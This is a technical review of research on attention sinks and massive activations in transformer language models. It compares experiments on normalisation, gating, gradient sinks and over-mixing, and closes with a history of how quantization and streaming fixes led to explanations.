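A head computes a key by multiplying each channel's value by that channel's row of the key matrix and adding the results. For the first token in the table, the key is 57.1 times one row plus 28.6 times another, plus a small remainder from the other 4,094 channels. If the rows have similar lengths and unrelated directions, the remainder is about 6% as long as the first two terms combined. The token's meaning is in that remainder, so every spike token has nearly the same key in a given head, whatever the word.

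A constant key makes a sink easy to learn, because the head only has to give its queries a shared component that points towards that key. The spike token then gets a high score from every query. Sun and colleagues report that in sink heads, ordinary queries lie closer to the spike tokens' keys than to ordinary keys, while in other heads they do not. They illustrate this with t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional points on a plane. t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods better than distances, so the drawings are weak evidence, and comparing the dot products would be a better test.

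Models trained with smaller heads provide stronger support. If a head needs many coordinates to separate the sink's key from the other keys, smaller heads should have fewer sinks. When Sun and colleagues increased the number of coordinates per head from 8 to 128, the sink ratio rose from 4.1% to 46.0%, and the largest activation rose from 291 to 3,818. The models with larger heads also predicted text better, but the pattern was similar when the researchers held the total size of the attention blocks fixed. The sink ratio was then 11.0% with 512 heads of 8 coordinates and 46.0% with 32 heads of 128.

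### Training models without large spikes

To test whether attention sinks depend on massive activations, Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different kinds of normalisation. They used Gu and colleagues' sink threshold of 0.3, but counted sinks at any token in the first half of the text, not only at the first token.

| Normalisation | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
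|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm (standard) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich norm | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich norm with query-key norm | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

Sandwich norm applies a second RMSNorm to the output of each block before adding it to the residual stream:

H(next) = H + Norm(F(Norm(H)))

If the gains are one, no block can then add more than 64 (the square root of 4,096) to any channel, so a value of 520 would need contributions from at least nine blocks. The query-key version normalises the queries and keys instead of the attention block's whole input. DynamicTanh replaces RMSNorm with a function that squeezes each channel separately into a fixed range.

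All three changes make the largest activation much smaller, while the sink ratio stays about the same or rises. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks do not depend on massive activations. In the lay summary of the conference version, *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks* (2026), they describe this as proof that the two can be separated.

The sandwich norm result does not quite support that conclusion, because 520 may still be large enough to have the same effect. If the other channels hold values of about 1, RMSNorm turns the 520 into 63.5 and the others into 0.12, so the token would have a nearly constant key, as it does with a spike of several thousand. Sun and colleagues report only the largest value in each model, not the typical one, so this remains possible.

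DynamicTanh provides a better test. With a multiplier of 0.5, it turns both 1,000 and 500 into 1, and an ordinary value of 1 into 0.46. One large channel can't shrink the others, so a spike can't produce a nearly constant vector by doing so. Yet the model with DynamicTanh has the highest sink ratio of the four, and its sinks are still at the first token. A transformer can evidently learn attention sinks without the mechanism described above.

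This does not show that ordinary models form their sinks without spikes. When spikes are unavailable, a model may learn another way to make the first token stand out. Sun and colleagues say that the DynamicTanh model uses "alternative strategies" but do not identify them.

The best evidence that spikes cause sinks in an existing model comes from the image model OpenCLIP. When Jiang and colleagues moved its high norms to patches they chose, the attention moved too. This is compatible with the DynamicTanh result, because sinks may have different causes in different models.

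Changes to the training settings give a less clear picture:

| Training settings | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.000075 | 11.8 | 18.6% | 1,447 |
| Learning rate 0.00015 | 10.7 | 31.8% | 2,251 |
| Learning rate 0.0003 (standard) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Learning rate 0.0006 | 10.0 | 51.5% | 3,773 |
| Learning rate 0.0012 | 10.2 | 39.2% | 2,723 |
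| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Twice as much training text | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |

Without weight decay, the largest activation more than triples but the sink ratio falls. With twice as much text, the largest activation halves and the sink ratio rises. Sun and colleagues infer that the size of massive activations is largely independent of the sinks. Across the five learning rates, however, the largest activation and the sink ratio rise and fall almost together.

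Normalisation may explain the last two rows of the table. Once a spike dominates its token's vector, making it larger hardly changes what the attention block receives. A jump from 3,818 to 12,275 should therefore not strengthen a sink, and a drop to 1,848 should not weaken it. These results show that the size of a large spike doesn't matter much, but they don't show that the model could do without the spike.

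The experiments have other limits. All the models follow one training recipe, and perplexity is the only measure of quality, so the models might still differ on tasks such as long reasoning or retrieval. The paper gives the training budget as 100 billion tokens, but its listed settings (5,000 steps of two million tokens) total only 10 billion. It also reports only one result per configuration. Repeated runs of much smaller models have varied widely in how much attention the first token receives, so a difference like 46.0% versus 44.7% means little.

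### One layer as the source of both

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* defends the view that massive activations cause attention sinks. It reports that massive activations emerge in one layer of each model: layer 7 in Qwen3-8B, layer 4 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 2 in Mistral-7B. These layers agree well with the blocks that Sun and colleagues identified. Their block 14, for example, is the feed-forward block of layer 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, Sun and colleagues found a second contributing block one layer later.

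In Qwen3-4B, the first token's vector grows in two steps. The gains of the RMSNorm before the feed-forward block enlarge it more than other tokens' vectors, and the feed-forward block then amplifies it much further. Removing that RMSNorm made the massive activation smaller but did not eliminate it. Without the feed-forward block, the first token's vector still grew in the middle layers, though the growth later faded. So even in this model, the layer is the main but not the only source of the massive activation.

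Its position can also shift after fine-tuning. The paper lists layer 6 for Llama-3.1-8B and layer 7 for the version fine-tuned to follow instructions. But An and colleagues found that fine-tuning hardly changed the outliers in LLaMA-2 and Mistral.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* concludes that massive activations, rather than softmax, cause attention sinks. The main evidence is that sinks become prominent in the layers after the massive activation. But the paper also reports a sink in the attention block of layer 7, which runs before that layer's feed-forward block creates the massive activation. Its suggested explanation is that the first token's vector already had a fixed direction before it became large. If so, the massive activation strengthens an existing sink rather than creating one.

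Softmax and massive activations are also compatible explanations. Softmax makes each head's attention weights sum to one, and the resulting need to place surplus attention somewhere could be why training creates a sink. The massive activation is how the trained model draws that attention to one token.

The researchers tried to weaken the sink by masking part of the first token's vector before each later attention block, choosing the channels with the largest RMSNorm gains. The sink became weaker but did not disappear. Average accuracy on five benchmarks changed little:

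| Share of channels masked in Qwen3-4B | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 64.43% |
| 10% | 64.91% |
| 70% | 64.63% |
| All | 37.89% |

The parts of this vector that matter to the model's performance must lie mostly in the 30% of channels with the smallest gains. Masking the channels with the largest activations instead cut accuracy on a set of science questions from 86.69% to 29.10%. The first method therefore probably leaves the massive activation largely intact, so the sink's survival is weak evidence about whether sinks need massive activations. The accuracy gains are also small, and in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same kind of masking without further training slightly lowered all five benchmark scores.

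### Sinks as a cause of spikes

Neither side has explained why spikes grow so large. In the normalisation example, a spike of 300 gives attention almost the same input as a spike of 1,000, so increasing its size has little effect on the forward pass. In *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, Chen and Yao (2026) propose an explanation based on backpropagation, which carries error signals back through the network during training. In their account, attention sinks come first and massive activations grow in response.

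A head's output for each token is a weighted average of values, so the gradient that reaches the sink's value vector is a weighted sum:

gradient at the sink's value = sum over later tokens t of (attention from t to the sink) × (gradient at t's output)

If 1,000 later tokens each give the sink 80% of their attention, any component that their gradients share is 800 times as strong at the sink as in a single token's gradient, not counting the sink's attention to itself. A token that receives 0.1% from each of them gets that component at only its original strength. Chen and Yao call this concentration a gradient sink. In models with about 100 million and 300 million parameters, they found that the gradients for keys, and especially for values, were far larger at the first token than elsewhere.

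RMSNorm can reduce this pressure. In the forward pass, it divides a vector by its root mean square, and in the backward pass, it shrinks the gradient by about the same factor. A vector with a root mean square of 17.5 passes back roughly 1/17.5 of the gradient it would at a root mean square of 1. A large activation at the sink token therefore protects earlier layers from excessively large gradients. In the trained models, RMSNorm scaled the gradient almost in inverse proportion to the size of the token's vector.

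To test the idea, Chen and Yao gave the model another way to reduce the gradient. Their method, V-scale, multiplies each value vector v by a factor that depends on its length:

scaled value = v × |v|² / (|v|² + C)

C is a positive number that each head learns. Long value vectors hardly change, but one whose squared length is C/9 shrinks to a tenth of its length, and its gradient becomes much smaller too. Sink tokens usually have short value vectors, so the method affects them most. The method doesn't change the formula for the attention weights.

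The models with V-scale kept their sinks, but the first token's vector in the residual stream became clearly smaller. The feed-forward outputs that create the spike shrank more than the attention outputs, which V-scale reduces directly. One would expect this if spikes serve to control gradients.

But V-scale also changes the forward computation. It helps a sink's value stay close to zero, which a head needs in order to do nothing. If spikes also help keep that value small, a model with V-scale would need them less, even if gradients played no part. A version of V-scale that changes only the gradients would separate the two explanations.

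Chen and Yao acknowledge that they explain why spikes are useful once sinks exist, but not how either develops during training. They also object to experiments that edit massive activations in trained models, because such edits change both the size and the direction of the token's vector. Normalisation removes most of the effect of size, so a sink that weakens after such an edit may have depended on the direction alone.

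Several results from other groups fit their proposal. Alibaba's gates and Miller's softmax, which both let heads work without a sink, also shrank the largest activations. DynamicTanh removed most of the spike but left the sinks in place. If spikes caused sinks, one would expect the opposite pattern.

The proposal is harder to reconcile with a model that Sun and colleagues trained to predict only tokens beyond the first 1,024 positions. Its sink ratio fell to 13.0%, but its largest activation rose to 38,470. Under the proposal, weaker sinks should have meant less gradient pressure and smaller spikes. But Sun and colleagues measured the sink ratio on 64-token texts, and the model had never learned to predict at that length, so its sinks may have been much stronger on longer texts.

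## What attention sinks do for the model

Attention sinks appear in nearly every softmax transformer, so many researchers suspect that they are useful. A sink may absorb attention that a head doesn't need, switch a head off when the input isn't the kind it specializes in, keep the tokens' vectors from becoming too similar, or help the model focus on nearby text. These proposals overlap, and some experiments support more than one.

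### A place for spare attention

Gu and colleagues trained LLaMA-style models with about 60 million parameters (not counting word vectors) on five billion tokens, changing one setting at a time. In the standard model, sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000 and grew stronger afterward. By the end of training, 18.18% of heads had a sink at the first token. Models trained for the same number of steps on far less text had no sinks, so a model needs enough data to learn to form them.

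To see what makes a good sink, the researchers gave each head an extra learned key that every token could attend to, with a value vector fixed in advance. If that value is zero, attending to the extra key adds nothing to the residual stream. The sinks then moved to the extra key, massive activations disappeared, and the model predicted text as well as before. With longer value vectors, the sinks moved back to the first token:

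| Length of the fixed value | Heads with a sink at the extra key | Heads with a sink at the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.34% | 0.00% |
| 1 | 70.03% | 0.06% |
| 5 | 44.43% | 3.71% |
| 20 | 1.51% | 25.88% |

Attention heads evidently put their spare attention where it has little effect. A sink that adds nothing to the output works as well as one that adds a constant vector, which counts against the idea that sinks exist mainly to add that vector. Adding a learned constant to the output without an extra key also left the sink ratio almost unchanged, at 17.53%.

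The result may also help explain why massive activations remained in the GPT-2 model with Miller's softmax and in gpt-oss-20b. A learned key lets a head raise the extra score for one token and lower it for the next, which neither Miller's change nor OpenAI's learned term allows. But these models also differ in other ways, so a proper test would compare all three designs in the same model.

Gu and colleagues also tested whether sinks depend on attention weights summing to one. They replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each score into a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the other scores. Only 0.44% of heads then had a sink. When they divided the sigmoid weights by their sum, the share rose to 30.24%, so the division matters more than the exponential function in softmax. In models with one billion parameters, the sigmoid without division lowered the sink ratio from 45.11% to 2.46%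 and removed massive activations, while the loss rose only from 3.07 to 3.10.

(Weights that don't sum to one have no natural sink ratio, so the researchers divided them by their sum for the measurement alone.)

This is strong evidence that sinks hold attention a head must place somewhere. It does not explain when a head has attention to spare.

### Heads that switch on and off

Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, studied this question with an artificial task simple enough to analyse completely. In the Bigram-Backcopy task, each text is a start marker followed by characters from a set of 64. Usually the next character depends only on the current one, with probabilities based on a sample of Shakespeare. But when the current character is a trigger ("t", "e" or a space), the next character is a copy of the one before the trigger.

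| Last two characters | Next character | Where attention helps |
|---|---|---|
| s, h | Random, with the usual probabilities after "h" | Nowhere |
| r, t | r | On the "r" |
| t, r | Random, with the usual probabilities after "r" | Nowhere |

A feed-forward block can learn the usual probabilities, because they depend only on the current character. Copying requires information from another position, which only attention can supply. Guo and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer and one head, in which the feed-forward block learned the probabilities and the head handled the copying. The head attended to the preceding character at the three triggers, and mostly to the start marker at other characters. The start marker had the shortest value vector in the text. They call the head active at the triggers and dormant elsewhere.

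They also explain how the sink and the short value vector develop together, which they call mutual reinforcement. Suppose that at an ordinary character, the head puts a share *a* of its attention on the start marker and the rest on other characters:

output = a × (value of start marker) + (1 − a) × (average value of the others)

The ideal output is zero, because the feed-forward block already makes the best prediction. Suppose both values point the same way, and the marker's has length 0.5 while the others have length 1. With *a* at 50%, the output has length 0.75. Raising *a* to 90% reduces it to 0.55, but the marker now contributes 0.45 of that, so training pushes strongly to shorten the marker's value. If that value falls to 0.1, the output drops to 0.19, and moving more attention to the marker reduces it further. The other characters can't have such short values, because the head has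 to copy them after a trigger.

The process slows as the marker's score rises above the others. When the gap is Δ, the attention left for the other tokens is roughly proportional to e^−Δ, so the pressure to increase Δ fades at least that fast. If Δ grows at a rate proportional to e^−Δ, it increases logarithmically with time. Guo and colleagues derived this logarithmic growth for their task and observed it in the small models, but their results for large language models were inconclusive.

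Some attention heads in real models use a sink as an off switch. In LLaMA-2-7B, Guo and colleagues found a head in layer 16 that is active on computer code and dormant on Wikipedia text. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes another in the first layer of Gemma 7B. It attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the beginning-of-text token. In the paper's example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the beginning-of-text token has the shortest. These are selected examples, so they don't show how many sinks work this way.

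### Keeping tokens distinct

Barbero and colleagues accept that sinks let heads do nothing, but propose a broader benefit to the model, which is that sinks limit "over-mixing". Attention averages information from different tokens, and over-mixing happens when repeated averaging makes the tokens' vectors alike.

Take three tokens whose vectors are the single numbers 0, 4 and 8. If a layer replaces each by the average of itself and all earlier tokens, they become 0, 2 and 4. The next layer gives 0, 1 and 2, so the differences halve each time. Real models also carry each token's own vector forward in the residual stream. If a layer takes a share *m* from the average and keeps the rest of the token's own number, the differences shrink by a factor of 1 − m/2:

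| Share taken from the average | Difference left after 32 layers | Difference left after 126 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.01% | practically none |
| 5% | 44% | 4% |
| 1% | 85% | 53% |

A deeper model therefore has to mix its tokens less in each layer to keep them distinct. Attention sinks can reduce mixing because a head that puts most of its attention on a token with a near-zero value vector takes little information from the other tokens.

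Barbero and colleagues support the argument with a bound on how much a change in one token can affect another token's final vector:

effect ≤ C^L × (sum over all paths of the product of attention weights along the path)

In this bound, L is the number of layers, C limits how much any layer can amplify a change, and a path is a route from one token to the other through the layers. Sinks lower the bound by taking attention away from the paths between ordinary tokens. The bound suggests that larger models and longer texts need stronger sinks, but it does not prove this, because it is only an upper limit and ignores how a change in the text would alter the attention weights.

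The researchers changed one word in Gemma 7B's input, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect on other tokens. The change spread much further when they removed the beginning-of-text token. This fits the argument that attention sinks limit mixing between tokens, but the change may also have spread further because the removal damaged the model in other ways. In a small model that they trained with this token always in first place, removing it lowered the sink ratio from 90.84% to 0.05% and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

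Their evidence on size comes from the LLaMA 3.1 family, with a strict sink threshold of 0.8. The last column follows from their figures:

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads with a sink | Heads per layer without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 32 | 32 | 45.97% | 17 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 80 | 64 | 73.49% | 17 |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 126 | 128 | 78.29% | 28 |

The share of heads with a sink rises with model size, as the account predicts. But the bound adds up the attention weights of all heads in a layer, and the number of heads per layer without a strong sink doesn't fall. Depth, width and the number of heads also increase together in these models. Gu and colleagues compared five model families using the looser threshold of 0.3 and found a clear increase with size only in Pythia.

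To test the effect of context length, Barbero and colleagues trained models with 120 million parameters on five billion tokens each, using training texts of different lengths. Models trained on 128-token texts had almost no sinks and those trained on longer texts had many, although their losses were similar. This is better evidence than the comparison of model sizes because the other settings stayed the same.

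### Sinks, massive activations and compression

If many tokens attend to the sink, its content could spread to all of them. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (ICML 2026) argues that sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, and that massive activations keep the sink's content from mixing with theirs. It reports that sinks returned in a model without massive activations when the researchers removed the sink token's value vector. One would expect this if massive activations help make the sink harmless to attend to, because removing the value vector has the same effect.

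Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, connect sinks to another pattern, in which the vectors in a model's middle layers appear strongly compressed. They stack all of a text's vectors at one layer into a matrix and measure how evenly the vectors' total squared length is spread across directions. The spread becomes very uneven in the same layers where massive activations and sinks appear.

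They prove that a massive activation must have this effect. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector, R the total squared length of the others, and α the share of R that lies along the first token's direction. The largest share that any direction can hold is then at least:

(M + αR) / (M + R)

If the first token's vector has a length of 1,000 and the 999 others each have a length of 1, the top singular direction accounts for at least 99.9% of the matrix's squared norm, even if the other vectors are all orthogonal to the first. So one long vector can make the whole matrix look compressed, even though the ordinary tokens may still differ as much as before. Compression in this sense is compatible with sinks keeping those tokens distinct.

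Removing the first feed-forward block's output for the beginning-of-text token in LLaMA-3-8B prevented the massive activation. It also eliminated attention sinks in the layers where 85 to 100% of heads normally had one. This is direct evidence that the block's output causes the sinks, but the removal changes both the length and the direction of the token's vector, so it doesn't show whether one change alone would remove the sinks.

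Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose that models work in three phases: roughly the first 20% of layers mix information broadly, sinks then limit mixing until about 85% of the way through, and the last layers refine the prediction. In Pythia-410M, sink strength in the middle layers varied between prompts, but mixing in the early layers hardly did. The limit on mixing therefore adapts to the text, much as the active and dormant heads do.

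### Favouring nearby text

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun and colleagues propose that sinks help a model to predict from nearby text. They noticed that heads with sinks otherwise attend mostly to tokens close to the current one. To test the idea, they varied which positions in a text counted towards the training loss of their 7-billion-parameter models:

| Positions that count | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
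|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 12.4 | 42.1% | 5,411 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 10.6 | 46.3% | 4,442 |
| 1 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

The maximum context length has little effect on the sink ratio as long as training includes the early positions. Excluding them makes the ratio fall sharply. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks come from training on short contexts, where a model learns to ignore distant text that doesn't help.

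A sink can't by itself make a head prefer nearby text. Suppose a head puts 60% of its attention on nearby tokens and 40% on distant ones. If a sink then takes 90% of the total, the shares become 6% and 4%. Their ratio stays the same because the ratio between two softmax weights depends only on their two scores. The sink weakens the whole head, which favours nearby text only if other parts of the model then supply a prediction based more on nearby text. On this reading, the proposal is a special case of switching heads off.

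The sink ratio may also have dropped partly because it was measured on texts of only 64 tokens. If the models in the last four rows form sinks only in long texts, their results would support the over-mixing account instead. Measuring the ratio on texts of 2,000 tokens would show whether they do.

The gating experiments give clearer results. The Alibaba results showed that gates can reduce sinks in much larger models too, but Sun and colleagues also varied the information the gate receives. Without a gate, the sink ratio was 46.0%.

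| What the gate depends on | One gate per channel | One gate per head | One gate for all heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token's current vector | 4.5% | 6.4% | 31.2% |
| Nothing (same for every input) | 42.2% | 41.3% | 44.3% |

A gate that depended only on the token's position left the sink ratio at 41.1%, and one that depended only on the token's original word vector left it at 31.1%. The second gate would be enough in the Bigram-Backcopy task, where the current character alone determines whether the head should be active. In these larger models it removes only about a third of the sinks, so whether a head should be active must often depend on the context as well.

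### Evidence that separates the accounts

All the accounts allow a head to use a sink to add little to a token's vector. They differ over why this improves predictions. A head's output may be irrelevant to the current token, or it may be one contribution too many to a model that already mixes too much. The accounts therefore make different predictions about some experiments:

| Experiment | Switching heads off | Preventing over-mixing | Favouring nearby text | Result |
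|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model | Sinks | No need for sinks | No clear prediction | Sinks |
| Deeper model | No clear prediction | More sinks | No clear prediction | More in LLaMA 3.1, no clear trend in most families |
| Longer training texts | No clear prediction | More sinks | Little change if early positions count | More at 120 million parameters, little change at 7 billion |
| Early positions excluded from the loss | No clear prediction | Sinks remain | Few sinks | Few, measured on short texts |
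| Gate that depends on the current vector | Few sinks | Few sinks | Few sinks | Few sinks |

The one-layer model is the clearest evidence that sinks can form without over-mixing. Its head forms a sink even though the model has no later layers in which repeated averaging could make tokens alike. Over-mixing could still strengthen sinks in deep models.

The results with fixed gates also support the idea that sinks act as a switch for attention heads. If a model only had to reduce its total mixing, it could learn to keep some gates nearly closed for every input and would need fewer sinks. The sink ratio hardly fell, which suggests that heads need to be off for some tokens and on for others. This argument is weaker than the one from the one-layer model, because nothing forces training to close the gates.

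The two experiments on training length seem to conflict. Barbero and colleagues found almost no sinks in a model trained at 128 tokens, while Sun and colleagues found them in 42.1% of heads at 256. The models differ nearly sixtyfold in size, so both results could be right. If the larger model is also deeper, sinks could help it limit over-mixing even in short texts. Testing this would require varying depth and training length separately in otherwise identical models.

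### Why the first token becomes the sink

A model needs some way to pick out the token that serves as the sink. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways the first token differs from the rest: it has the first position in the rotary encoding (RoPE), and it can attend only to itself because the causal mask hides later tokens.

They first gave the first token's key the rotation of a random later position. In a separate experiment, they forced the sixteenth token to attend only to itself in every layer. Both used 100 texts of 64 tokens without a beginning-of-text token. The table shows the share of heads with a sink at the token in question:

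| Model | First token, normal | First token, key rotation changed | Sixteenth token, normal | Sixteenth token, attending only to itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 93% | 93% | 1% | 84% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 92% | 91% | 0% | 74% |
| Qwen2-7B | 82% | 79% | 0% | 51% |
| Pythia-1B | 73% | 75% | 0% | 47% |
| Mistral-7B | 3% | 15% | 4% | 15% |

Changing a token's position has little effect, but isolating a token turns it into a sink in four of the five models. Massive activations also appeared at the isolated token. These results support the earlier informal tests on Qwen3-8B. Mistral-7B responds weakly. It also has few sinks at the first token unless the text starts with the beginning-of-text token, in which case 98% of its heads have one.

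Kiya and colleagues suggest that the important property is an attention output made of a single, unmixed value vector. When a text repeats one token, every position has this property because all the value vectors are the same. In Llama-3.2-3B, such a text produced massive activations at every position, and attention was spread among them. After the researchers inserted a different token, the massive activations remained only at the positions before it. Three of the five models behaved this way consistently. Gu and colleagues had already found that repeating one token lowers the sink ratio to zero in LLaMA models, and proved that all the repeated tokens then have identical vectors.

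The rotation experiment changed only the first token's key, so it doesn't rule out every effect of rotary encoding. But Gu and colleagues also trained a model with no position encoding, and 20.35% of its heads had a sink, slightly more than the 18.18% with rotary encoding. Neither experiment shows whether sinks at later full stops form in the same way.

The first position is also only the sink's default location. When Gu and colleagues put random tokens in the first two positions of every training text, the sink moved to the second position. It also moved to the second or third position when they put a fixed token there. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that inserting an end-of-text token into a text usually moves the strongest sink to that token, whether or not the model has gates. The gates reduced the attention on the sink by a factor of 2.8 to 5.4 but hardly changed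 the sink's location. This suggests that what makes a token the sink is a separate question from why heads need one.

### Whether softmax makes sinks necessary

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that a softmax model cannot succeed at one kind of task without a sink. In this task, each text has a start marker, one trigger and ordinary tokens with random content. At the trigger, the model has to output the average of all the tokens so far except the marker. Everywhere else, it has to output zero.

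Under the single-layer theorem, as the model's largest error approaches zero, its attention to the start marker approaches 100% at every position except the trigger, for nearly all texts. The proof is by contradiction. If ordinary tokens received 10% of the attention at some position where the output should be zero, their value vectors would have to be almost zero. But at the trigger, the model has to average the content of the same kind of tokens, using the same value matrix. Two texts that differ in one such token would then give almost the same output, although the correct answers differ. The start marker has no content to preserve, so the matrix can map it to zero without causing this problem. This also explains the start marker's small value in the Bigram-Backcopy task.

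The proof covers any attention whose weights always sum to at least some fixed positive amount and in which adding a token never raises another token's weight. Ran-Milo also constructs a model that solves the task perfectly without attending to the marker. The model replaces softmax with ReLU, which turns negative scores into weights of exactly zero.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The models consist only of attention, with one head per layer and no feed-forward blocks or residual stream. They must also be almost exactly right even on the worst input. For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees a sink in only one layer, at one position. A language model can tolerate a small unwanted output from a head, so the theorem doesn't determine how many of its heads need sinks.

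Softmax language models can work with few sinks. One of the models that Sun and colleagues trained with smaller heads had a sink ratio of 4.1% and reached a perplexity of 11.3, compared with 10.1 for the standard model. The lack of sinks may not be why its perplexity was higher, because smaller heads also limit a model in other ways. A model with a gate for each channel had a sink ratio of 4.5% and a perplexity of 10.0. Models therefore don't need sinks to predict text well if their heads have another way to switch off.

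Whether sinks require softmax is less certain. Ran-Milo writes that they do not appear in models based on Mamba, an architecture that carries a running summary of the text instead of comparing tokens through softmax. But *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports that the first token receives the largest share of Mamba's implied attention. That share increases with depth and is greatest in the final layers, whereas sinks in LLaMA-2-7B weaken there. The two patterns may therefore have different causes, even though both favour the first token.

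## How engineering workarounds turned into explanations

Much of the research on activation outliers started with practical failures. Eight-bit inference failed on large models, chatbots broke down in long conversations, and a new image model gave poor results with a program for finding objects. Researchers found a fix each time, and some went on to ask why the models needed it. By 2026, researchers were studying the outliers in their own right. *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models*, which Qiu presented in a talk at ICML that year, describes them as a rescaling mechanism in which a few very large values, together with softmax or RMSNorm, shrink all the others.

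### Who cited whom

The table lists the main steps, with the problem that each group started from and the earlier work that it cites.

| Date | Work | Starting problem | Finding | Earlier work cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Clark and colleagues | What BERT's heads attend to | Idle heads attend to the separator | – |
| August 2022 | Dettmers and colleagues | Eight-bit inference fails on large models | A few channels hold the outliers | *BERT Busters* and other studies of outliers in BERT-era models |
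| June 2023 | Bondarenko and colleagues | Fixes for rounding are costly | Idle heads produce outliers | Clark, *BERT Busters*, Dettmers, their own 2021 paper |
| July 2023 | Miller | An apparent bug in the attention formula | Softmax gives heads no way to abstain | Bondarenko |
| September 2023 | Xiao and colleagues | Chatbots fail in long conversations | Surplus attention goes to the first tokens | *SmoothQuant*, Bondarenko, Miller |
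| September 2023 | Darcet and colleagues | DINOv2 works badly with an object finder | High-norm patches hold global information | A 2020 translation model with extra memory tokens |
| 2024 | Sun and colleagues | Little is known about the models' internal workings | Massive activations act as constants | Clark, Dettmers, Bondarenko, Miller, Xiao, Darcet |
| 2025 | An and colleagues | How different kinds of outlier relate | Outliers scale a head's output | Dettmers |
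| 2026 | Qiu | Whether outliers have a function | Outliers rescale the other values | Takes up the term "attention sink" |

Su and colleagues divide research on attention sinks into three overlapping phases: practical use from 2023, interpretation from 2024 and mitigation from 2025. The dates in the table fit this scheme only loosely. Clark and colleagues interpreted heavy attention to the separator token in 2019, and the Qualcomm researchers redesigned attention to prevent outliers three months before StreamingLLM put sinks to practical use.

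The citations don't form a single chain. Dettmers and colleagues cite several studies of large channels in earlier models but not Clark's paper on idle heads. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort had already connected large channels with idle heads in 2021, when they linked BERT's largest activations to its attention on the separator token. Their 2023 paper cites both Clark and Dettmers.

Xiao and colleagues came to the subject by a different route. They compare their sinks to quantization outliers but cite neither Clark's paper nor *LLM.int8()*. In an appendix, they report that BERT-base attends heavily to the separator in most layers, which Clark and colleagues had found four years earlier. They treat the work of Darcet and colleagues as parallel to their own. Of the papers in the table, the 2024 study of massive activations is the first to cite all these lines of work.

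The researchers reached similar findings while working on different problems, but they had more contact with one another's work than the citations suggest. Mike Lewis is an author of both *LLM.int8()* and the StreamingLLM paper, although the second doesn't cite the first. Guangxuan Xiao was the first author of *SmoothQuant* before he worked on streaming. Sun and colleagues thank Darcet for discussions. Five of the papers in the table have at least one author from Meta, formerly Facebook.

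### What Dettmers and Xiao remember

In his 2022 blog post, Dettmers describes a small test of two pitches for *LLM.int8()* at NAACL, a conference on language processing. One pitch was about running large models in eight bits without losing accuracy, and the other was about emergent outliers and how they change what transformers learn. He concluded that quantization research is like printers, in that "Nobody cares about printers" but everybody is happy when they work. He devoted most of the post to the outliers and announced a further project to understand them.

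The anecdote explains how he chose to present the work, but not how he found the outliers. According to the paper, the survey of outliers was critical to developing the sixteen-bit workaround. So at least part of the description came before the workaround and served a practical purpose.

In a comment under the post, Jonathan Kummerfeld asked whether changing the architecture could provide the same benefits as the outliers. Dettmers replied that it seemed possible. He and his collaborators were already altering the architecture and seeing faster training, but had not analysed what happened to the outliers. Bondarenko and colleagues published that kind of analysis in 2023.

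Xiao writes on the MIT HAN Lab website that, as an intern at Meta in the summer of 2023, he was assigned to make a language model handle conversations longer than its training texts. The model collapsed when the first tokens left the cache, which puzzled him because those tokens often meant little. He plotted the attention in models such as LLaMA-2 and saw that much of it went to the start of the text. This reminded him of sink nodes, which receive connections but send none out, from an undergraduate course in graph theory.

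Keeping four early tokens solved the problem, and he then asked why the model needed four rather than one. That question led his team to train new models with a dedicated sink token.

Xiao wrote this account in August 2025, the week OpenAI released its gpt-oss models. He traces the learned softmax term in those models to StreamingLLM. With two years of hindsight, he makes the history look more continuous than it was. For example, under the heading "Not a New Phenomenon", he describes the 2019 finding about BERT's separator token, which the StreamingLLM paper doesn't cite.

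### From a fix to a test

A fix that works narrows down the cause of a problem but doesn't establish it. Xiao and colleagues replaced the first four tokens with line breaks to check whether their content mattered. Bondarenko and colleagues asked why models have outliers, instead of looking for another way to quantize them. Sun and colleagues trained GPT-2 with explicit biases to remove the supposed cause of the outliers, which was the model's need to create its own biases.

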